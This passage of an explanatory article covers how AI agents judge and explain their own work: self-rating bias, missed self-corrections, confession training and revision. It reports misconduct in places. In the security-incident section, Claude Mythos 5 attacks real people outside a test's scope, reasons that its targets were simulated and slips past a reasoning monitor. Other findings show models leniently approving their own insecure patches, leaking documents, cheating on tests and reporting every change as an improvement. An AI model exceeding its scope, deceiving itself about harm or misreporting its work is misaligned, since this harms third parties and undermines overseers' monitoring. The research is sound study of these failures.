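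The reviews were also social occasions where pilots compared themselves with one another, newcomers learned how the squadron did things, and members bonded. The researchers list social control among the reviews' functions too, meaning that the group used them to keep its members in line. So even a review without formal penalties can have consequences, because a pilot who makes excuses does so in front of colleagues whose respect matters. This may help keep people honest, but only where the group respects candor more than a clean record.

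The study covered one squadron and had no comparison group, so it can't show that the reviews improved the pilots' flying or which feature kept them candid. It does show that clear standards, peers and regular self-criticism can coexist in a working unit. An agent working alone has no colleagues whose opinion it might care about, so a developer would have to replace peer pressure with checks on the claims in the agent's review.

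### When the cause really is outside

Encouraging people to blame themselves can replace self-serving explanations with ones that are just as wrong. Maslach argues in *Inference from Extreme Failure in Organizations* that people often get the blame for failures caused by shocks from their environment. Formula One drivers with the very worst results are not the ones with the lowest expected skill, presumably because the worst results often involve problems such as mechanical breakdowns. Those drivers are still the most likely to be fired, except by high-status teams.

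Blaming one person can also end an investigation too early. Zillman (2015) reports on a study in the *Academy of Management Journal* which found that organizations investigated less thoroughly when a failure could be traced to a single source, and made fewer of the systemwide changes that such problems usually need. This held whether or not they had blamed the right person. Even when responsibility is clear, reviewers should therefore also examine what allowed the mistake to do damage.

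Self-blame can be accurate without leading to improvement. People who blame a failure on their lack of ability tend to expect more failures and lose motivation, because they see ability as something they can't change. An agent that writes "I was careless and should be more thorough" might likewise take responsibility without identifying anything to do differently. If it wrote "I treated 'held' as 'paid'", it would take just as much responsibility and also suggest a fix.

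An agent that wrongly blames itself can make its later runs worse, for example by abandoning a good payment service after one unlucky failure. An instruction to "take full responsibility" would encourage this. The review needs to find the true cause, whether or not the agent was at fault.

### Measuring the attribution gap

The way to test for this is to compare an agent's explanations with the true causes. The attribution gap is:

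gap = share of failures blamed on outside causes − share of failures that had outside causes

Suppose an agent fails 200 runs, and 60 of the failures (30 percent) had outside causes. In its reviews, the agent blames outside causes for 110 failures (55 percent). Subtracting the actual share from the share in the reviews gives a gap of 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. A positive gap means that the agent blames outside causes too often, and a negative gap means that it blames itself too often.

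The gap alone can mislead, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. An agent that blamed outside causes in a random 30 percent of its reviews would have an average gap of zero, although it would be wrong about 42 percent of its failures. A trial should therefore also report two error rates. The excuse rate, x, is the share of the agent's own mistakes that it blames on something outside. The false self-blame rate, y, is the share of outside failures that it blames on itself. If e is the share of failures with outside causes, then:

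gap = (1 − e)x − ey

In the example, the agent might have made excuses for 56 of its own 140 mistakes (x = 40 percent) and blamed itself for 6 of the 60 outside failures (y = 10 percent). If 70 percent of the failures had outside causes instead of 30 percent, the same two rates would give a gap of only 5 points. The agent would look almost unbiased without being any more honest, so gaps from different sets of tasks are comparable only if the mix of causes is similar.

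Researchers who study people at work rarely know the true causes of an outcome, but developers can set them when testing agents. For example, they can make a payment tool reject every request in randomly selected runs, so that no agent could complete the booking. In other runs the tool works normally, and the agent is responsible for any failure that a sound sequence of actions would have avoided.

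Many failures are caused partly by the agent and partly by something outside it, as when a tool returns an error and the agent doesn't read it. A workable rule is to count a failure as the agent's own if the agent took a step that was wrong given what it knew at the time, and correcting that step would have made the run succeed. Under this rule, the agent isn't faulted for a sound decision that had an unlucky result, or for a harmless slip in a run that failed because of an outage.

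A trial should also have the agent explain its successes. An agent that cites outside causes for 55 percent of its failures and 55 percent of its successes may know little about how it contributed to either. If it cites them for 55 percent of its failures but 5 percent of its successes, and lucky successes were about as common as unlucky failures, its explanations are self-serving.

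## How language models judge their own work

The attribution gap concerns how an agent explains failures that an external check has confirmed. Often no such check exists, and the agent must first judge whether its work was any good. In 2026 several research groups tested how well models do this by keeping the work the same and changing only whether the model saw it as its own.

### The same patch in two parts of a conversation

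Developers can ask a model to check its work in two ways. They can add a question at the end of the run, when the work is in the model's own earlier message. This takes little extra compute because the model can reuse the computation it has already done on the conversation. Or they can start a new conversation and paste the work into a user message. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared these two methods with a third, in which the model wrote and rated its work in a single response. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released in 2025 or earlier.

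In one of the main experiments, models tried to fix bugs in real open-source software. Each model wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code) and rated its correctness out of 10. The researchers then ran the software's own tests to check whether the patch worked. They chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so there would be enough wrong patches to study.

They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that the model rated a randomly chosen passing patch higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings would give 0.5 and perfect ones 1.

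GPT-5 rated patches it had written itself. When it rated them in a new conversation, its AUROC was 0.99, meaning it put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (eight wrong pairs in 100) when it rated them in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 (11 in 100) when it wrote and rated a patch in the same response.

The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of passing ones. General leniency would not explain the drop, because adding two points to every rating would leave the patches in the same order and the AUROC unchanged. Suppose an agent submits any patch that it rates at 7 or above. If the bias raises a broken patch from 5 to 8 and a working one from 9 to 9.5, the agent submits both, when it would otherwise have submitted only the working one.

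The researchers found similar shifts when models judged risk. In one test, they planted comments in code that led models to write insecure patches, then asked models whether to approve the patches. Models were up to five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it was presented as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email. It rated some of these leaks 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was presented as something it had just done. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

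Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it rated the risk of its code did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling models in a new conversation who had written the code also had little effect. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt named that model, another model or no author. Asking models to judge "fairly" or "objectively" changed little too.

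The bias was strongest when a model rated work it had actually produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the conversation presented the patches as Claude's own. Developers often test a reviewing model on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models, and Khullar and colleagues warn that such a test can make a self-reviewer look more reliable than it will be in use. Measuring how well an agent reviews itself therefore requires testing it on its own output.

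The bias doesn't always appear. When models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, seven of the ten were harsher on average toward essays presented as their own. The conversations in these experiments were short, and the researchers did not study long runs in which the harness replaces part of the context with a summary.

### Work labeled as one's own

A second experiment seems to contradict the finding that naming the author has little effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. All ten gave higher scores to work labeled as their own than to work labeled as another model's.

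One experiment was designed to rule out the possibility that models recognize and prefer their own writing style. Each model was given 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and asked to choose the 20 that would work best together. The models then rated one another's choices from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Since the models wrote no new text, there was no style to recognize.

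When the choices were unlabeled, seven of the ten models gave their own choices higher average scores than other models' choices. Some models had made better choices, though. Kimi K2.6 rated its own more than a point higher than the rest, and nearly every other judge also ranked them near the top. The researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The remaining preference for a model's own work was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

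The researchers then paired choices that a judge had scored about equally and labeled them as either "your own selection" or another language model's choice. Half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the other label, and the effect was just as large when the label was false. Who had actually made the choice had no detectable effect.

Six judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as another model's than they gave to unlabeled work. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro raised their scores for "own" work but did not reliably lower them for work labeled as another model's, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for the latter. A reviewer told that a contribution came from a teammate might therefore judge it too harshly, which could do as much harm as leniency if the teammate was right.

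The two studies conflict less than they appear to:

| | Khullar and colleagues | Chae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work rated | Mostly code and actions, often with a right answer or a clear risk | Sets of story ingredients, and later research proposals |
| Main sign of authorship | Position in the conversation | A sentence naming the author |
| Effect of naming the author | Averages typically within 0.5 points on a ten-point scale | 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 |
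| Ratings with no sign of authorship | Separated good patches from bad almost perfectly | No preference for own work after adjustment |

The measured effects of naming the author are also fairly similar in size. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7 percent of the range, or 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test with research proposals, overall scores shifted by 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Khullar and colleagues would have counted a shift that small as little or no effect. They saw much larger swings when a model judged an action it had just taken.

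The type of work probably matters too. A label can more easily sway a judge rating a story's originality than one reading code that either works or doesn't. Chae and colleagues did not test tasks with checkable answers and say the effect there is unclear. Even in judgements of taste, the label did not always raise scores, as judges rated research proposals labeled as their own as more novel and exciting but slightly less feasible.

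Both studies support doing a self-review by putting the work in a new conversation without saying whose it is. This removes a source of bias with little extra effort, although it can't give the reviewer knowledge that the agent lacked.

### Wrong claims in the model's own reasoning

A review that gives a run a low score must also identify which step was wrong. Models are worse at this when the mistake is in their own reasoning. Tsui (2025) found that models tend to correct an error that comes from outside but leave the identical error uncorrected in their own output, and called this the "self-correction blind spot". Tsui also found that adding the word "Wait" could prompt a correction, and traced the problem to training data that contains few examples of a writer correcting a mistake.

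Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether the blind spot depends on the message roles described earlier. They planted a wrong claim in a model's private reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept only the problems on which the model continued without correcting it. They then told the model to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result. In some conditions, they also gave it an exact copy of the claim in a user message, a tool's reply, or a block marked as memory inside a system message.

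The researchers counted how often the model openly said the claim was wrong. They tested nine models on up to three kinds of problem, giving 12 combinations of about 30 problems each. At least one outside role raised this rate by a statistically significant amount in ten of the 12 combinations, and the largest increase in each of those ten ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. The table shows some of the results.

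| Model and task | Claim only in the model's own reasoning | Copy in the most effective outside role | Most effective role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93% | User |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 87% | Memory |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, arithmetic | 17% | 70% | Memory |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | User |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | User or memory |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% (not significant) | User or memory |

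These figures overstate what a developer could expect from choosing one role in advance, because the best role differed between combinations. Presenting the claim as a tool's reply raised GPT-4o's rate by 47 points but Llama's rate in arithmetic by only 3.

Pointing at the right line explains only part of the increase. When the researchers repeated the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning, the rate rose by only 7 points, compared with 53 when they put it in the memory block. Warnings that earlier thoughts might contain errors also failed, and two of the three versions made Qwen less likely to name the mistake. Tsui's "Wait" was unnecessary, since a user message containing only the claim did at least as well as one beginning with "Wait" in 10 of the 12 combinations.

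However, the extra corrections did not lead to more correct final answers. Qwen got the final answer right in 77 percent of cases when the claim was only in its own reasoning, and in 80 percent when a copy appeared in the memory block. Llama's rate fell from 70 to 57 percent. None of the changes in final answers was statistically significant, though 30 problems are too few to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim.

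Silent correction may be enough for someone who only wants the answer, but it is a poor basis for a review. An agent that recalculates the price of a flight and moves on has fixed its booking, but it has left no record of the mistake for its next run to learn from. Putting a doubtful claim in a user message could therefore improve a written review even if it doesn't help with the task under review. Whether revising an answer makes it more accurate is a separate question.

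Where a false claim first appears may matter more for final answers. In another test, Chen and colleagues took problems that Qwen had solved correctly and inserted a false claim. Qwen adopted it about 83 percent of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but at most 3 percent of the time when it came from an outside role. Adding a one-sentence instruction to treat the memory block as true and not verify it raised the rate from 3 to 70 percent. A harness that loads saved lessons with an instruction to trust them could have the same effect.

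The method also requires knowing which claim to move. In these experiments, the researchers knew because they had planted it. An agent reviewing its own run would need to present every important claim for checking or find the suspicious ones another way. Most of the models are also old now, and those that already caught their errors gained little. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, named the error every time, wherever the claim appeared.

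### Two security incidents

The experiments so far used short, artificial tasks. Two investigations in 2026 examined models that had worked for hours and caused trouble in the real world. Both involved tests of hacking skill, in which a model tries to break into a practice target.

In July 2026, during a cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the scope of the test.

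Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used a simulation to resume the run from just before the attack. They edited the summary that the model used as its memory of the run, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested the target was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the target.

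With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm.

This finding depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the target was real, they saw clear evidence of a gap between answers and behavior in just three models. The replays also took place in a simulation, so a model that suspected this was right, and might have behaved differently outside it. The original attack is stronger evidence of how a model behaves outside a simulation, because its target was real.

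The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models made about whether the target was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that it was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the target was an AI because its files included instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants too. Careless reasoning alone should have produced at least some bad arguments that the target was real.

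Anthropic investigated four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real.

Anthropic's researchers showed each tool reply from that run on its own to new sessions of the same model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The new sessions judged 79 percent of the replies to be real. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only 1 percent as signs of the real internet, had described 72 percent as part of the simulation, and hadn't addressed the question for the remaining 27 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody asked the model the question during the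 run. Still, as with GPT-5 and its patches, the same model judged the same evidence very differently in a new conversation.

How often the model acknowledged possible harm also changed during the run. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged in about 88 percent of its answers that they might. By the 250th of roughly 1,900 actions, the figure had dropped to around 15 percent, and later it was close to zero. It rose again after the harness summarized the context for the second time, but not after the first.

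Anthropic suspects that the model continued because of its own recent activity. When researchers inserted a reminder of the test's scope just before a harmful action, the model stopped 90 percent of the time, compared with only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent told at the start of a long run to review itself honestly may likewise need the instruction again when the review begins.

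An agent's explanations can also mislead its reviewer. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic had first reported that the models seemed to believe they were attacking simulated targets, but later wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. It is safer to show the reviewer the actions and tool replies first, and to reveal the agent's explanations only after the reviewer has recorded its own judgement.

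### Rewarding an honest report separately from the task

Developers can also train models to be candid. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., OpenAI, December 2025) describes one method. After the model answers, it is asked for a "confession", a report on how well it followed its instructions and where it fell short. In training, the confession is rewarded only for honesty, and its contents do not affect the reward for the original answer.

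Suppose a model cheats on a programming task by tailoring its code to the tests, and earns one point because the code passes. If it lost the point for admitting this, training would teach it not to admit cheating. If the code and the admission are rewarded separately, the model keeps its point for the code and can earn another by admitting that it cheated. This applies the principle behind blame-free reviews to training.

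An honest confession must still be more likely than a denial to earn the second point. Suppose the grader of the confessions catches a false denial with probability q and wrongly rejects a true admission with probability r. An honest confession then earns 1 − r points on average, and a denial earns 1 − q, so honesty scores higher only if q is greater than r. If the grader catches 30 percent of false denials and rejects 5 percent of true admissions, honesty earns 0.95 points on average and denial earns 0.70. But if the cheating is so subtle that the grader almost never catches a denial, and it sometimes rejects an honest admission, the training will reward denial.

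Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and tested it for misbehavior such as inventing facts, ignoring instructions and cheating on tasks. When the model misbehaved in its answer, it often admitted this in its confession. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, so asking for a separate report accounted for much of their honesty.

Rewarding confessions separately doesn't discourage the original misconduct, because a model that cheats still earns the reward for the task. Developers have to address that in how they reward the task. A confession also can't include a mistake the model hasn't noticed.

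Another difficulty is that the model confesses in the same conversation where it did the work. Khullar and colleagues cite confessions as an example of monitoring that presents the work as the monitor's own, an arrangement that made models more lenient in their experiments. Training for honesty might overcome this leniency, but their study didn't test a model trained this way. A developer could test such a model by asking for one report in the original conversation and another in a new one, then comparing both with an external check.

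Candor may also depend on who the model expects to read the report. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that its answer was a private note operators would not see, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13 to 27 percent. The effect was small and the answers were inconsistent, but the result is a reason to keep the reader and the consequences the same when comparing types of self-review.

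### Whether models share the human bias

These results look much like self-serving attribution in people, but that bias concerns the causes of a result, and none of these studies measured how often models blame outside causes for failures that were their own fault. Khullar and colleagues measured ratings of correctness and risk, and the two investigations looked at whether models recognized that they were doing harm. A model could overrate its work and still explain the causes accurately once a test had shown that the work was wrong.

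Models behave most like people when they go easiest on their worst work, since that is where people have the most to excuse. A similar cause is much harder to find. If a model were protecting something like self-regard, telling it "you wrote this" should matter about as much as showing it the work in its own earlier message. In Khullar and colleagues' tests, telling the model made little difference, while showing the work in its earlier message made a large one. Chae and colleagues found that such statements did have an effect, but false labels worked as well as true ones, and the judge models gave research proposals labeled as their own lower marks for feasibility.

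Chen and colleagues' results also fit an explanation based on training. Developers train models to respond to messages from users and tools, but much less to identify and reject a line of their own reasoning. Renaming the "memory" tag with a nonsense word cut Qwen's rate of open correction from 70 to 30 percent, which something like pride would not explain. But the researchers couldn't confirm their own explanation by examining the model's internal activity, so the mechanism remains unknown.

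The Mythos 5 incidents are harder to explain by message roles alone. The tool replies came from outside the model, yet it still read them in whatever way let it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that wrongly concludes the chosen approach is acceptable. They also suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Anthropic looked for a cause in the model's training and found no single one. It found examples of biased reasoning in training records, but they did not become more common as training went on.

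People also tend to persist with a plan because they have started it, and the fading effect of Anthropic's reminder looks similar. But a model could persist even without pride to protect, because after hundreds of actions toward one goal, most of the text in its context points toward the next action.

The choice of remedy depends on the cause. Reassuring people that a review carries no penalty helps partly because it makes admitting a mistake less threatening, but nobody has shown that models experience such a threat. Moving the work to a new conversation can help whether or not the model has anything like an ego, because it changes the text that the model judges from.

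A developer could learn more about the cause by comparing the attribution gap in these two arrangements. The same model would explain each failure from a set of runs with known causes twice, once at the end of the original conversation and once in a new one with the full run record. If the model made fewer excuses for its own mistakes in the new conversation, without wrongly blaming itself more often, the original conversation would be part of the cause. If it made just as many excuses, they might come from an expectation that plans usually work, which a new session of the same model would share.

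## Revising an answer without new information

A reviewer can judge work fairly and still make it worse, because every revision risks spoiling an answer that was right. Whether revision pays off on average depends on three numbers:

- p, the share of answers that are right at first
- r, the chance that review repairs a wrong answer
- b, the chance that review breaks a right answer

Review can repair only wrong answers and break only right ones, so accuracy changes by:

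change = (1 − p)r − pb

Suppose a reviewer corrects 25 percent of an agent's wrong answers and makes 5 percent of its right answers wrong. If the agent is right 80 percent of the time, its accuracy changes by 0.2 × 0.25 − 0.8 × 0.05, a gain of one percentage point. If the agent is right 90 percent of the time, the change is 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.05, a loss of two points. The result is worse for the more accurate agent because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that review can make wrong.

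The break-even point is p = r / (r + b), or about 83 percent in this example. If breaking a right answer does twice as much harm as repairing a wrong one does good, it falls to about 71 percent. That ratio may be realistic for an agent that books flights, since canceling a good reservation can do more harm than leaving a bad one in place.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often revision repaired wrong answers and broke right ones in 29 open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B got 17 percent of a set of school math problems right at first. Revision repaired 35 percent of its wrong answers and broke 19 percent of its right ones, raising the model's accuracy by 25.5 points. The larger Llama 3.1 70B got 89 percent of a set of yes-or-no reading questions right at first. Revision again repaired 35 percent of the wrong answers and broke only 5 percent of the right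 ones, but the model's accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

### Early optimism and its critics

In 2023, papers on Self-Refine, Reflexion and similar methods reported that models could improve their work by criticizing it. Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced several of the reported gains to how researchers had run the experiments.

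Some experimenters used the correct answer to decide when a model should stop revising. They never asked a model to reconsider a right answer, so no right answer could become wrong and accuracy could not fall. Even a model that guessed at random would have improved. When Huang and colleagues let the models decide whether to keep an answer, accuracy fell.

| Model and task | First answer | Revision until the answer is right | One unaided revision | Two unaided revisions |
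|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school math | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school math | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

They also found that in a sentence-writing task from the Self-Refine work, the request for feedback described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When they put the full description in the original prompt, first drafts scored 81.8 percent and revision lowered the score to 75.1 percent. Revision also takes extra computation, which a developer could use in other ways. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers, producing nine responses in all, got 83.0 percent of the math problems right, while a majority vote among nine independent answers got 88.2 percent.

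A survey the next year reached a similar but less sweeping conclusion. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks through prompted self-criticism alone. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers divide into parts that a model can check separately. Correction worked well with reliable outside feedback, and models could also learn to correct themselves from large amounts of training data.

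### Newer models

Revision still often makes answers worse. Zhang found that it lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 that used yes-or-no reading questions. In a test of 11 models on those reading questions, all five versions of the instruction to revise lowered average accuracy. The versions that pushed models to change their answers did more harm than a neutral one, which suggests that a review that assumes there is a mistake can introduce one.

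Zhang also trained small programs to predict, from features of the first answer such as the model's confidence, whether revising it would help. On the reading questions, Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell from 80.8 to 72.3 percent when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0 percent when it revised only the answers a program selected. On problems about inferring causes, revising every answer raised Qwen3 Coder's score from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, but revising only the selected answers produced none of that gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every program was tested on new questions.

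Results are better for tasks where a model can check its answer against explicit rules. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logic problems in which they had to set variables to true or false so that a whole formula was true. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. Revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 35 to 65 percent and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97 to 100 percent. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1 percent of the problems.

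Revision helped less on expert-level multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected about 16 percent of its wrong answers but changed about 27 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by 1.2 percentage points, but only because two-thirds of its first answers were wrong. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored worse as a result. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a majority vote over new attempts, so the models might have gained as much by using the extra computation that way.

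### Do models revise or start again?

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models revise. Paid annotators and five models answered the same questions, then saw an earlier answer and decided whether to keep it. In one task, they had to match an answer to a math question with the reasoning behind it, choosing from four options. People's average accuracy rose from 83 to 88 percent. Four of the models stayed about the same or got slightly worse, while DeepSeek-R1 rose from 94.8 to 95.3 percent.

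In another task, people and models read a film review and estimated its rating out of ten. People's squared error fell by 18 percent when they revised, but every model's error grew, by between 5 and 29 percent. The models changed their answers more often than people did, and their changes made the answers worse about as often as they made them better.

The researchers tested whether the models were using their first answers at all by comparing revision with a new attempt, running each condition ten times. In the math task, four of the five models did about equally well either way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did two points worse when it could see its first answer. The researchers conclude that models mostly generate an answer afresh, whereas people tend to make a few targeted corrections. In at least one exception, Claude gained 1.8 points from revising in a third task, about the order of events.

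Revising did not help newer models on the math task either. GPT-5.2's score fell from 84.2 to 83.1 percent, and GPT-5 mini's from 96.8 to 96.4 percent.

The instructions may have exaggerated the problem. They described the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked whether the model agreed, which could encourage needless changes. When the researchers told models to revise a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less and did less damage, but still some. People may also have benefited from practice, since they had already seen the task once.

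A model can sometimes improve its answer without outside information. A logic formula contains everything a model needs to solve it, so the model can discover that its first answer fails by checking it against the formula. An agent that overlooked an error message can likewise benefit from rereading its run record. Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't become less uncertain about the right answer by revising this way, but that claim is too strong as a general rule. Unaided revision is most promising when checking the work is easier than doing it and the agent already has the evidence it needs.

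### Reflection inside the reasoning

Reasoning models often review their work in the long reasoning they write before answering. They may reach one solution, doubt it and try several others. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first solution with later ones in five open-weight models, using contest math and graduate-level science questions. Its figures imply that later solutions repaired a wrong first solution only 1 to 8 percent of the time.

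Later solutions replaced a right first solution with a wrong one more often than they corrected a wrong one. Among the questions where the first solution, the later ones or both were wrong, 13 to 21 percent went from right to wrong and 1 to 7 percent went from wrong to right. We can't calculate b from these figures because they leave out the questions where both were right, and there may be many of those.

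The researchers also inserted messages into Qwen3-8B's reasoning that pointed out an error it had made early on. When the message appeared during the model's first solution, the model corrected the error 67 percent of the time. When it appeared during later solutions, 64 percent of responses were fake corrections, which changed the wording but kept reasoning from the same mistake, and another 31 percent made no correction at all.

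This was one small model, but a fake correction would be a serious problem in a self-review because it looks so much like a real one. An agent might write that it now understands "held" doesn't mean "paid" and still report the flight as booked. When an agent admits an error, a reviewer should check whether it also changed the conclusions that depended on that error.

### Forcing a review into a fixed format

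A developer might try to prevent vague reflections by making the agent fill in a form. Zhou (2026) tested this in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, using Qwen3-8B and 100 questions that required combining facts from several documents. After a wrong answer, the model wrote a reflection and tried again, up to five attempts in all. It reflected freely in one condition, while in the other, software blocked any token that did not fit a set format, so the model had to choose one of five error types and write a rule for correcting it.

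Accuracy was 50 percent with free reflection and 38 percent with the form. With the form, the model correctly answered 11 questions it had missed with free reflection, but missed 23 it had answered correctly, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The diagnoses suggest why the form did worse, as 96 of the 100 first diagnoses attributed the error to the formatting of the answer rather than a failure to find or combine the facts. In 58 cases the model repeated the same formatting error until it ran out of attempts.

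Some of those diagnoses may have been correct, because Zhou reports that the grading could reject an answer over small differences in format. Zhou also chose 55 of the questions because free reflection had eventually solved them, which may have favored that condition. The result shows that a valid form can contain a useless diagnosis, but it doesn't rule out all structure, and larger models may do better with a form. The agent could instead analyze the run in ordinary prose and fill in the form afterwards, though this is untested.

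### Agents that grade their own progress

An agent that revises something in a loop can build on its own mistaken judgments. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied an agent that edited a website's signup pages. After each round, a simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of visitors would sign up. The agent could not access the simulator.

The experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change, using three six-round runs for each. The website began with an average of 33 signups.

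| Basis for keeping a change | Highest signups | Final signups | Kept changes that did not raise signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 95.0 | 76.7 | 56% |
| A stronger model that read the files | 100.0 | 86.7 | 44% |
| The simulated signups | 113.0 | 113.0 | 0% |

The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 rounds, but signups did not rise in 56 percent of them. In one run that relied on its reports, the agent reported six improvements in a row. Over the first three rounds, it raised signups from 33 to 104 by removing unnecessary steps and rewriting the landing page. It then added testimonials and other conventional touches, each of which lowered signups, leaving them at 91.

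This arrangement kept every change the agent gave a reason for, so it didn't test careful self-review. The stronger model's reviews were a fairer test of judgement without outside evidence. It read the complete files, the latest changes and its own past verdicts, and had instructions to reject any change that lacked good evidence. It still accepted 40 percent of the changes that failed to raise signups and rejected 37.5 percent of those that succeeded. Its reasons were sensible by the usual standards of web design, but nothing in the files showed how these visitors would respond.

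Success in a second task meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as having exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The stronger model made no mistakes on this task, but half of the changes kept based on the agent's own reports still achieved nothing.

The outside check kept a change only if signups rose, so its error rate was zero by definition. The final scores are only a rough guide because each arrangement had just three runs. But the errors of the other two arrangements were measured, and they show how much a reviewer can miss when the evidence of success lies outside the text it reads.

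The outside check was also incomplete. The simulator rewarded the agent for removing email verification. The stronger model's feedback had been that this would only add unverified accounts, and a business that wants real customers might well agree.

### What supplies new information

The outside check kept b at zero for the website, as the correct answers did for models in the 2023 experiments. Huang and colleagues objected that anyone who already has the correct answer doesn't need the model. But a developer can often check a result without knowing the answer, for example by counting signups or running a program.

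A check can help even if it makes mistakes. Suppose a test fails 80 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones, and the agent reviews only answers that fail. If r and b stay at 25 and 5 percent, the change for an agent that is right 90 percent of the time is:

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.016

Review now adds 1.6 points instead of subtracting two. The gain would be smaller if the agent relied too heavily on the test and became more likely to change right answers that failed it. Even if b rose to 20 percent for those answers, review would still produce a slight gain.

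Tao and colleagues tested the simplest kind of outside information by telling models only whether their first answer in the math task was right. The models then kept at least 97 percent of their right answers but were much less successful at correcting wrong ones. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would be right 33 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41 percent of its wrong answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37 percent and GPT-4o 33 percent, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only 17 percent each. For the weaker models, the feedback helped mainly by stopping them from changing right answers to wrong ones.

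More detailed information should make repairs easier. A failed software test may show that a function returned 4 when it should have returned 5, which gives the agent something to investigate. The airline's database and the booking tool's documentation can do the same for a flight booking. In a long run, the agent also has to find the step that caused the problem, which a failed test may not show.

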